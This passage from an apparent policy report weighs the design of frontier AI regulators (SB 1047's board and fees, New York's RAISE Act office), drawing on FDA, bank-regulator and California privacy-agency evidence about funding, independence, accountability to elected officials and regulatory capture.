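How much influence this gives the largest company depends on whether the law fixes the office's total budget or the rate companies pay. New York's law in effect fixes the budget, by recovering the office's full cost. If the largest company stops paying under such a law, the other seven make up the difference and the office loses nothing. Their charges quadruple, but a company with $500 million in revenue still pays only $125,000. If the law instead fixes the rate at 0.00625% of revenue, the office loses three-quarters of its budget when the largest company leaves, so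 its officials would have good reason to keep that company happy.

Proposition 26 would complicate basing fees on revenue in California. A company with 75% of the revenue probably does not create 75% of the regulator's work, since its safety protocol may take no longer to read than anyone else's. Courts have often judged such formulas by whether they are fair to payers as a group, so the formula might survive. A charge for each model or filing would be easier to defend but would burden small companies more.

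### The objection to industry funding

The economist Samuel Hammond objected to the Division's fees in *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). He presumed that California had chosen fees because of its budget deficit, and called them "a terrible policy practice". He argued that agencies that depend on the industries they regulate are "both less democratically accountable and more prone to regulatory ...". He offered no evidence for either claim in the essay, which was mainly about the bill's scope and liability rules.

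The claim that an agency escapes legislators' control needs to be tested separately from the claim that companies influence it. An agency could escape legislators' control and still treat companies harshly, or it could obey legislators closely while companies influence both the agency and the legislators.

### Whether fees weaken democratic control

Legislators have strong control over an agency that must ask them for tax money every year, because they can question its leaders, attach conditions to the money and cut its budget. An agency with its own income may not need their approval to spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sets its own charges on banks and spends the money without an annual vote in Congress, so Hammond's claim fits it well.

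The objection fits the Division poorly, because legislators would have had to appropriate the fees and could have refused them as easily as tax money. A weaker form does apply. Legislators who must choose between funding a regulator and funding a school will examine the regulator's budget closely, and they may be less careful when companies pay.

Fees can weaken a legislature's formal control over a regulator, as the FDA's history shows. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees that help finance its reviews of new medicines. Congress must renew the programme every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the fees and the agency's performance goals with the industry, then send the agreement to Congress. Legislators can change it, but if they let the programme lapse, the agency might have to dismiss many of its reviewers. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim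 calculated in *JAMA* in 2020 that fees paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

That is reasonable evidence for Hammond's claim, but the problem comes from the negotiations and the expiry date as well as the source of the money. SB 1047 gave companies no right to negotiate the Division's goals, and its fee power had no expiry date. The RAISE Act does not provide for such negotiations either.

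Legislators can also keep control by setting a regulator's budget before the fee is calculated. Congress, for example, sets the Securities and Exchange Commission's budget, and the commission adjusts a charge on share sales to recover that amount. Investors and brokers bear the cost but do not determine how much the commission can spend.

### Whether fees lead to capture

Drug reviews became faster after the FDA began charging fees. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Both drug companies and many patients wanted faster reviews, so speed alone does not prove that the industry had captured the FDA.

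In *Health Affairs* in 2003, Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues examined whether the source of the FDA's funding affected its review times. They compared those times with the number of staff and the share of funding that came from fees. Reviews were faster when the agency had more staff, regardless of who paid for the staff. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers hurried to please the companies paying their salaries, although the study didn't measure the quality of their decisions.

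Studies of drug safety before and after 1992 give mixed results. The accounting office found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.10% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. That difference, about one drug in 270, is too small to support a conclusion. Cassie Frank and colleagues found a larger difference in *Health Affairs* in 2014, using a broader measure and up to 16 years of follow-up. For every 100 drugs approved before the fees, 21.2 later received a serious new warning or left the market, compared with 26.7 for every 100 approved afterwards. But medicines, monitoring and attitudes to risk also changed over those decades, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the fees.

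In exchange for the fees, the FDA had promised to finish most reviews by fixed deadlines. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Avorn published a more revealing comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, between drugs approved in the two months before a deadline and similar drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a serious new warning were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers replied that the association remained after corrections.

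If that association is causal, the damage came from the FDA's promise to finish its work by a certain date in return for the fees. A regulator can charge fees without such a promise, and neither the Division nor DIGIT had to make one to developers. For the first ten years, the FDA could also use its fees to review applications but not to monitor drugs already on sale. The Division's fees could have supported all its duties, including publishing incident reports.

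Faster approval had large benefits too. In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. The calculation depends on economic assumptions about the value of new drugs, and it counts only harms serious enough to lead to withdrawal. Even so, the estimates are a good reason not to assume that every change companies welcomed harmed the public.

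Evidence from banking is closer to Hammond's concern. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied federal bank regulators whose fee schedules changed slope at particular bank sizes, which let them compare banks whose fees differed for reasons unrelated to safety. Banks that paid higher fees received more lenient regulation. Their explanation is that a regulator worried about its budget has more revenue to lose from a bank that pays high fees.

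In an extreme case, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal regulator of savings banks, got between 12% and 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual. A US Senate investigation found that examiners had identified hundreds of serious problems at the bank from 2004 to 2008, but that the office took little formal action until shortly before the bank failed in September 2008. Fees were not the only possible cause, since the office also preferred cooperation to enforcement. But a bank could take its fees to another regulator by changing its type of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the thrift office.

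An AI developer cannot choose a different New York office to regulate the same model. It could threaten to leave the state, but under the RAISE Act the remaining developers would then cover DIGIT's costs. The banking evidence is therefore strongest as an argument against fixed-rate charges and against regulators competing for fee-paying companies. It is weaker as an argument against recovering costs from companies that have nowhere else to register. Companies can also influence a regulator through its appointments, staff and sources of information, no matter who funds the regulator.

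### Why companies might still pay

Supporters of fees can argue that taxpayers should not have to pay for overseeing rich companies whose products create the risk. The fees would be small for those companies. Even if the office had a $10 million annual budget, eight developers splitting it equally would each pay $1.25 million a year. By comparison, SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

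Fees can also protect a regulator when tax revenue falls. A new office would otherwise compete with schools and hospitals for money, and companies that disliked it could lobby legislators to leave it short of staff. The protection is only partial, because California's legislators have repeatedly borrowed from dedicated funds during deficits and could have left the Division's fees unspent. The appropriation rule that answers Hammond's complaint about democratic control would also have given companies a reason to keep lobbying the legislature.

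## Independence from elected officials and the objection that regulators are unelected

Elected officials can have a great deal of power over unelected regulators. Much depends on who chooses a regulator's leaders, who can dismiss them and who can tell them what to do. Legislators who control its budget do not necessarily control its decisions. Critics of SB 1047 complained that the officials in charge would be unelected. That was true of every member of the proposed Board of Frontier Models, and it is also true of everyone who works at DIGIT.

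### Five parts of independence

A regulator is independent of elected officials to the degree that they cannot appoint, remove, fund or direct its leaders at will. Fixed terms increase independence, because a governor who inherits a board has to wait for seats to become vacant. Political scientists have scored regulators on features like these. Fabrizio Gilardi, for example, published an index of the independence of European regulators in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in 2002.

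A much cruder scale is enough to compare the American designs. A score of 0 means elected officials face no limit, 1 means they face some limit, and 2 means they face a strong one. The last column shows the California Privacy Protection Agency, an existing regulator with a similar board.

| | June 2024 board | August 2024 board | DIGIT | California Privacy Protection Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
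| **Appointment** | 1: governor chooses three of five | 1: governor chooses five of nine | 0: governor chooses the superintendent above it | 1: governor chooses two of five |
| **Fixed terms** | 0: none | 0: eight-year limit, no guaranteed minimum | 0: none | 0: eight-year limit, no guaranteed minimum |
| **Removal** | 0: at will, by default | 0: at will | 0: no protection in the RAISE Act | 0: at will |
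| **Budget** | 1: fees, which legislators must release | 0: ordinary state budget | 1: charges on developers, which legislators must release | 2: yearly sum guaranteed by ballot measure |
| **Direction** | 0: no ban on instructions | 2: members may not take instructions | 0: reports to the superintendent | 2: members may not take instructions |
| **Total out of 10** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The June text had no rule on removing members, but California's Government Code has one. If an office has no fixed term, whoever appointed the officeholder can remove them at any time.

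The totals overstate the August board's independence. Its ban on taking instructions earns two points, but members have no protection from dismissal, so the ban depends mostly on members being willing to lose their jobs.

DIGIT has the least independence of the four. When Governor Hochul announced it, she called it a "central, authoritative body" for digital safety but gave no details of its structure or authority, according to National Law Review. The state Senate's power to confirm the superintendent is also limited, because an acting superintendent can run the department before senators vote on anyone. When the previous superintendent resigned in 2025, Hochul appointed Kaitlin Asrow as acting superintendent from October 18, according to Orrick's *Kaitlin Asrow appointed as Acting Superintendent of NYDFS* (2025).

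A regulator can be independent of industry without being independent of politicians, and vice versa. The August board's members could not hold a financial interest in a company they regulated, which protected them from industry, but politicians could dismiss them at will. A board with long fixed terms and no conflict-of-interest rules would be better protected from politicians than from industry. Political control can also weaken a regulator's independence from industry, because companies with influence over a governor can use it to influence a regulator the governor controls.

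### The objection and its premises

Daniel Jeffries, the start-up executive who warned that rules could change overnight, also told Goldman that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". Another opponent went further, claiming that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail people merely for researching AI. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) called this claim hyperbolic. The Division could not have prosecuted anyone. A developer could have faced a perjury charge for knowingly lying in a certification, but not for an honest mistake.

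Jeffries's remark combines several complaints. Vague standards are a problem whoever writes them, and the procedure for making regulations in California would have prevented the board from changing them on a whim. What remains is the complaint that the board was unelected, which can be stated as an argument:

1. People who make binding rules should answer to voters.
2. Members of the board do not answer to voters.
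3. Therefore they should not make binding rules.

The conclusion follows if "answer to" means the same thing in both premises. If it means that voters can remove the rule-makers directly, the second premise is plainly true, but the first would rule out most of American government, since unelected officials write binding rules on food safety, air pollution and bank capital. If it means that voters can remove someone who can remove the rule-makers, the first premise is much more plausible, but the second is false for the August board.

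### Whether accountability requires election

A critic could accept the stricter meaning and argue for electing regulators. California elects its insurance commissioner because voters passed a 1988 ballot measure requiring it. Several other states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity prices.

There is some evidence that electing regulators makes a difference. In a 2003 paper in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that residential electricity prices were lower in states that elect their utility regulators than in states that appoint them. They argue that people choose a governor on many issues at once, such as taxes, schools and crime, so a governor can appoint regulators who favour the industry without losing many votes. In a separate election for regulators, electricity prices are the main issue.

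This finding supports the critics' view that control through a governor is weaker than direct election. But it would be unwelcome to many opponents of SB 1047, because the elected regulators were tougher on companies. It may also apply poorly to AI, because households see their electricity bill every month, but few voters could judge whether a commissioner had chosen a sensible compute threshold or read a safety protocol carefully. Candidates would also need campaign money, and AI companies would have more reason than anyone else to provide it.

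Electing regulators does not guarantee good oversight either. California's tax board, the Board of Equalization, has elected members. In 2017, after state auditors found that members had interfered with its staff's work, legislators transferred most of its powers to a department whose director the governor appoints.

### The controls on the August board

If indirect control counts as accountability, the next thing to examine is how much control elected officials and the public would have had. The enrolled version of SB 1047 and California's general laws provided several kinds:

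- **Confirmation.** The state Senate could have rejected any of the governor's five nominees. It had no vote on the Speaker's two.
- **Dismissal.** The governor, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee could each have removed their own appointees at any time, but not one another's.
- **Appropriation.** Legislators could have refused to pay for the work. This is a blunt instrument, since cutting the budget to stop one bad regulation would also have slowed down the good ones.
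- **The limits in the statute.** The board could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold or created a licensing system.
- **Court review.** A company could have challenged a regulation as unlawful, but not merely as unwise.
- **Open meetings.** California's Bagley-Keene Act generally requires state boards to meet in public, announce their agenda at least ten days ahead and keep to it. DIGIT has no board, so it has no such meetings.
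- **Repeal.** Legislators could have abolished the board by a simple majority if the governor agreed. If the governor vetoed the repeal, they would have needed two-thirds of each house, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

This long list of controls refutes the claim that the board would have answered to nobody. Critics can reply that having many weak controls is itself the problem. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in the *American Political Science Review* in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, he argued, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible.

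If the Government Operations Agency had raised the compute threshold too far, and a model just below the new threshold had then helped someone attack a power grid, everyone involved could have blamed someone else with some justification. The agency's officials could have pointed out that the board approved the change, and board members could have replied that they only voted on what the agency sent them. The Speaker could have blamed the governor's appointees, and legislators could have blamed the experts they had given the job to.

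The reply is reasonable, but weaker in this case than it first seems. The governor appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency and would have appointed five of the board's nine members, so angry voters would have had one obvious person to blame. But they might not have been able to punish that person, because California limits its governors to two terms and Newsom was already in his second when the bill reached him.

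Dividing appointments among several politicians protects a board from any one of them, but makes responsibility harder to trace. DIGIT has a clearer chain of responsibility, from the governor to the superintendent to the office. DIGIT is therefore in one sense the most accountable of these regulators, though it is the least independent, and a critic who objects to unelected power should prefer it to the board.

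### The case for insulating regulators

Some political scientists think the lack of an electoral mandate can be an advantage. The best-known is Giandomenico Majone, who studied the growth of regulatory agencies in Europe in the 1990s. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he argued that democracies need some "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies designed not to be directly accountable to voters or elected politicians.

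His argument starts from a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A policy that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a governor promises strict rules for AI developers. A year later, shortly before an election, a company with thousands of employees in the state asks for an exemption. Refusing could mean fewer jobs and donations now, while the benefit is a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. The governor grants the exemption. Other companies can foresee this, so they never take the promise seriously and invest less in safety from the start.

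Majone proposes giving the decision to someone who does not face election. This makes a politician's commitment credible because the politician can no longer easily break it. It can protect companies as well as the public. After a frightening accident, an elected official may want to be seen punishing somebody, and a developer that followed the rules would be safer with a regulator whom the governor could not dismiss.

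The main evidence on independence comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse economic growth. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause, because countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and low inflation.

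Even if central bank independence reduces inflation, the comparison with AI regulation is loose. Anyone can check a central bank's results against published inflation figures. An AI regulator is supposed to prevent rare catastrophes, so years without one might mean that the regulator is doing well, is lucky or was never needed. With so little evidence from results, the public would have to judge an independent regulator mainly by its reasons and procedures.

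Majone himself thought delegation to independent experts was legitimate only for policies that can make nearly everyone better off, and that elected politicians should decide policies that mainly take from one group and give to another. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in the *Journal of Common Market Studies* in 2006 that most policies have both winners and losers, and that without competition between parties nobody can be sure experts are pursuing what voters want.

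Frontier AI regulation involves both technical decisions and value judgments. The mostly technical decisions include how to count training operations and what an auditor must examine. The value judgments include how much risk of mass casualties the public should accept in return for faster medical research, a question that an expert in biological weapons has no special authority to answer. Setting a compute threshold involves both, because lowering it imposes costs on more developers and raising it leaves everybody else with more risk.

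A sensible division would have legislators choose the general limits and officials apply them to particular companies. Protection from dismissal is most useful to officials when they apply the limits, because politicians are most tempted to do a favour or settle a score in individual cases. The August board approved general rules and did not decide individual cases, and its members could lose their seats at any time. Supporters therefore could not have defended it with Majone's argument. In both California and New York, an elected attorney general would also have made most decisions about whom to sue, so insulating the rule-makers would not have removed electoral pressure from enforcement.

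### Unelected executives

Supporters of regulation answer that tech leaders are unelected too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Its signatories wrote that decisions about whether to develop minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The Assembly committee quoted the passage in its analysis of SB 1047.

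The reply succeeds against anyone who treats "unelected" as a sufficient objection. If no regulator decides how carefully a company must test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, the company's executives decide, and voters cannot dismiss them, see their internal reports or attend their meetings. People who would suffer in a catastrophe have even less say over the company than over a state board.

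The fact that company executives are also unelected does not prove that a board of regulators would make better decisions. Executives usually know more about their own models, and they can lose money, customers and lawsuits if they are wrong. The two kinds of power may also need different justifications. A company makes decisions about its own product, while a regulator can impose a duty on every company in the field, including those that disagree with it. Most people accept that governments need an electoral mandate to give orders and that private businesses don't need one to run their own affairs.

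That distinction is weakest where a company's private decision puts millions of outsiders at risk. Even there, comparing boards with executives overlooks the possibility that elected legislators could write the safety rules themselves. A supporter of the board still has to explain why legislators should not do so, and the best explanation is that legislators lack the time and expertise, not that executives are unelected.

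### The California Privacy Protection Agency

California already has a regulator on which to test these arguments, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Voters created it in November 2020 by passing Proposition 24. The agency writes regulations, investigates businesses and imposes penalties, so it has more power than the Board of Frontier Models would have had.

Much of the structure of the board in the August version of SB 1047 seems to be copied from the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to the agency's *Board Handbook* (2024), its board members must remain free from outside influence and may not take instructions, but they serve at the pleasure of the official who appointed them, for no more than eight consecutive years. The August version of the bill had the same rules in nearly the same words. The governor appoints the privacy board's chair and one other member, and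 the attorney general, the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each.

Two differences make the privacy agency more independent of elected officials. Proposition 24 guarantees it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. The measure also bars legislators from amending the law without another public vote unless the change is consistent with the measure's purpose, so they could not simply repeal it. The agency is also better protected against industry influence. For a year after leaving, a member may not work for a business the agency took action against during the member's tenure or the five years before it. For two years after leaving, the member may not be paid to represent anyone in a matter before the agency.

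#### The draft rules and the legislators' letter

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on businesses' use of automated decision-making, and the board spent more than three years drafting them. According to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*, the draft would have required businesses to assess and report privacy risks, carry out annual cybersecurity audits and give consumers more control over how automated systems used their data. The draft covered many ordinary businesses as well as AI developers.

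On February 19, 2025, 18 of California's 120 legislators, from both parties, sent the board a letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). They argued that Proposition 24 did not mention AI and that the legislature had never given the agency authority to regulate it. They told board members to work with the legislature and governor "rather than act alone". They also cited estimates that the draft would cost Californians $3.5 billion in its first year and initially eliminate 98,000 jobs.

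The "unelected" objection in this letter came from legislators, who have the best standing to make it, but the California Chamber of Commerce drafted the letter. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this to reporters for Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The signers may well have agreed with every word, but board members who saw the legislature's letterhead and took the letter to represent voters' views were also reading a business lobby's arguments.

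Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this kind of oversight in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1984. Legislators usually wait for an affected group to raise a "fire alarm" about an agency and then respond, and they rarely search for mistakes themselves. This is an efficient way to control officials, but it works best for groups with the staff and money to notice a problem and report it. Businesses and their representatives had sent 90% of the comments on the draft before the agency held listening sessions around the state, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*.

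Other groups cited the voters' authority to argue the opposite. In April, nearly 30 unions, digital rights organisations and privacy groups urged the board to continue. EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025) argued that the agency had "proper democratic authority" and should follow the voters' directions. Both sides had a reasonable claim. Voters had approved a measure that called for rules on automated decisions, but few can have had a view on how broad the definition should be.

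#### The governor's letter and the board's retreat

Newsom wrote to the board on April 23, a date given by the law firm Fisher Phillips. He warned of "substantial costs" and asked the agency not to venture "into areas beyond its mandate". He said his office had been making the same point to agency staff "over the last year". Board members could not take instructions from him, but he was free to tell them and their staff what he thought, and he could dismiss two of the five members.

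About a week later, the board voted unanimously to narrow the draft. LAist reported that the board removed the phrase "artificial intelligence", stopped regulating advertising based on people's online behaviour and defined automated decision-making more narrowly. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Staff were evidently estimating something narrower than the $3.5 billion in the legislators' letter.

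The board adopted the final rules on July 24, again unanimously, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The Office of Administrative Law approved them in September, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for those systems, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The first cybersecurity audit certifications, from businesses with revenue above $100 million, are due in April 2028. The smallest businesses have until 2030.

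Neither side was satisfied. On the day of the vote, the same Chamber of Commerce complained that the board had "seemingly ignored" the suggestions of Newsom and some two dozen legislators (CalChamber, 2025). That complaint is hard to reconcile with a draft that had lost most of its reach. In *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, Consumer Watchdog accused the agency of getting "cold feet".

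#### What caused the retreat

The timing suggests that elected officials made a difference, but they were not the only influence. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had written and sponsored Proposition 24, thought that his colleagues were exceeding their legal authority. KQED reported that he also feared lawsuits meant to overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. Such doubts from a law's author might lead a board to narrow its rules even without a threat from a governor.

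The power of dismissal cannot easily explain the result either. Newsom could have removed only two of the five members, but all five voted for the change. None of the 18 legislators, acting alone, could have removed anyone.

Appointments may have mattered more. Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, and Ashkan Soltani, the agency's executive director, both left in the months before the vote. Le had held the Speaker's seat since 2021, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments*. A later Speaker, Robert Rivas, gave it to Brandie Nonnecke, the founding director of a technology policy centre, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. She voted for the narrower rules but said she worried that companies might end up "writing the exam by which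 they're graded". Rivas appointed Nicole Ozer in December 2025, according to the agency, now called CalPrivacy. The Speaker fills only one seat, so all three held the same one within about five years, although the law allows each member to serve for up to eight.

The case is strong evidence against the claim that an appointed board cannot be made to respond to criticism. The board in this case had a guaranteed budget and a mandate that legislators could not repeal, yet it gave up most of what its elected critics had attacked. The Board of Frontier Models would have had neither protection.

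The episode should also worry people who are reassured by elected officials' influence over the board. Officials applied the pressure through letters and conversations, rather than through a statute, a budget vote or a public hearing at which legislators had to defend their position. Voters who disliked the outcome would have had trouble finding anyone other than the board who had formally decided it. Elected officials got much of what they wanted while the unelected board members took responsibility for it, which is close to the opposite of what Jeffries feared.

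### Trump v. Slaughter

The US Supreme Court ruled on a federal version of the same dispute in 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, although a statute let him remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29 the court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions from dismissal without cause.

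The majority relied on Article II of the federal constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single president. The commission issues binding regulations, judges cases and sues in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority classified all of this as executive power, so the president had to be able to remove the people who used it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only then would officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

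That sentence is the "unelected" argument, using the second meaning of "answer to". Roberts required that an elected person be able to dismiss commissioners, but not that commissioners themselves be elected.

Three justices dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the constitution does not mention removal, that the historical record is more mixed than the majority admitted, and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be different. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

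Neither ruling controls how a state designs its own regulators. Article II is about the president, and the Supreme Court has long accepted that states need not copy the federal separation of powers. California departs from the federal model by electing its attorney general, insurance commissioner and several other executive officers separately, so no single person holds all the executive power in the way Roberts described.

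The leading California case is *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005). Legislative leaders appointed eight of the commission's twelve voting members and could originally dismiss them at will. After an appeal court ruled that this gave legislators too much control over an executive body, the legislature gave these members fixed four-year terms, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the new arrangement. Legislative leaders would have appointed only four of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models, but they could have dismissed those four at will, so a company would have had some basis for arguing that the design was unlawful. Fixed terms would have weakened that argument and made the board more independent.

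As a result, states can now protect regulators from dismissal in a way that Congress probably cannot. If Congress created a commission to write binding rules for frontier AI, the president could very likely dismiss its members at any time. A state could, within the limits of its own constitution, give members of a similar commission fixed terms and allow their removal only for misconduct.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to preserve some independence, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. States could use these too. If the August board had needed six votes to approve a regulation, the governor's five appointees could not have approved one alone, even if the governor had replaced all of them.

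### Whom the public trusts

Polling shows that Americans distrust both the government and companies to handle AI well. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The 1,013 AI experts Pew also surveyed were only slightly more trusting, at 53% and 55%.

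In the same survey that found low confidence in government, 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Critics therefore cannot fairly cite distrust of officials as evidence that voters want officials to stay out of regulating AI.

Trust also depends on who holds office. In a spring 2025 Pew survey, 44% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54%), whose party had just won the presidency, than among Democrats (36%). Independence might help a regulator keep the confidence of both parties, or it might leave the regulator without a strong supporter in either.

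None of these questions distinguished between elected and appointed officials. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, came a little closer, finding that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. But testing a model is different from writing rules for its developer. When Pew asked in 2017 about a system in which experts, not elected officials, make the decisions they think best for the country, only 40% of Americans called it a good way to govern.

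## Capture by AI companies and by campaign groups

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would give control of AI regulation to the largest developers, or to a small network of safety campaigners. Some of its early admirers later complained that technology companies had greatly weakened the bill. All of them were alleging regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves a private interest against the public interest.

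### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad rule that no company sought is therefore not capture, nor is a good rule that a company successfully lobbied for.

The RAISE Act offers a simple illustration. Suppose a company asks DIGIT for permission to send its summaries of internal risks once a year instead of every three months:

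- The request is lobbying.
- If the company's engineers show, truthfully, that the most important tests take ten months, they have given expert advice.
- If campaigners object and DIGIT reasonably finds the company's evidence stronger, the campaigners have lost an argument.
- If the company exaggerates how long the tests take so that it can hide a dangerous model, and officials go along because they hope to work there, DIGIT has been captured.

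An outsider might see the same meetings and the same decision in the last three cases, so capture is easy to allege but hard to prove. Reiss (2014) argues that calling a close relationship between regulator and industry "capture" condemns it in advance and hides its possible benefits. Still, the danger is real in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI meets all of them: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in few hands.

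### Stigler's theory and a stricter standard of proof

In his classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Companies want favours that only a government can grant, above all protection from competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake also organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler's examples included occupational licences, which keep newcomers out of a trade. If the theory holds for AI, leading developers will welcome expensive safety rules that start-ups can't afford.

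Stigler also thought that researchers could infer a law's real purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method, because nearly every regulation benefits somebody. They also warn against treating motive as proof. If neighbours heard a man arguing with his father days before the father's murder, the police would have a suspect but not a conviction. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

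1. Explain what the public interest is in the case, in terms that evidence or argument could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss apply their standard to a letter of 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what he expected, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases, since companies rarely document an intention to harm the public, but they think false alarms are more common.

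Their other correction to Stigler matters more for AI. Companies can also capture policy by weakening or preventing regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". They think most plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind, and their examples include federal rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. Anyone who opposes a new AI regulator because companies might capture it therefore has to consider whether having no regulator would suit those companies better.

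Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it could but is still better than nothing. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it completely. Moss and Carpenter suspect, in their conclusion to the same book, that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer.

Campaign groups can also capture a regulator. Carpenter and Moss note that activists or unions might value safety, for example, more than the public does and push a regulator to share their priorities. The accusation that AI safety groups capture regulators is therefore coherent, but it has to meet the same standard of proof as the accusation against companies.

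### The charge that SB 1047 would protect large developers

Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" in an interview published by the firm. He argued that large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the definitions to their advantage, and that start-ups, academics and open-source researchers would lose out. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Goldman reported that many people had been suspicious since May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI.

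Most of the companies that critics said would benefit from the bill opposed it. Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would deter innovation, and Google wrote that it would make California one of "the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters (2024). OpenAI also opposed it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, said the companies' opposition proved the critics "exactly wrong".

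That goes a little too far, because a rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its smaller rivals more. Two large developers, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, also ended up favouring the bill. The better answer to Midha is the $100 million cost threshold, which exempted nearly every start-up. The R Street letter complained that, as computing became cheaper, a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation entirely. This may be a flaw in the bill, but a threshold that burdens the leaders and spares those catching up does the opposite of creating a barrier to entry.

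The argument about open models is stronger. Many start-ups build on models that large companies release for anyone to download. If fear of liability had discouraged those releases, companies that keep their models private would have gained. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that few developers would build on a model that its maker might have to shut down. The bill eventually limited the shutdown duty to copies under the maker's control, which answered much of her objection. A drop in releases would have been capture only if the companies that benefited had worked to bring it about.

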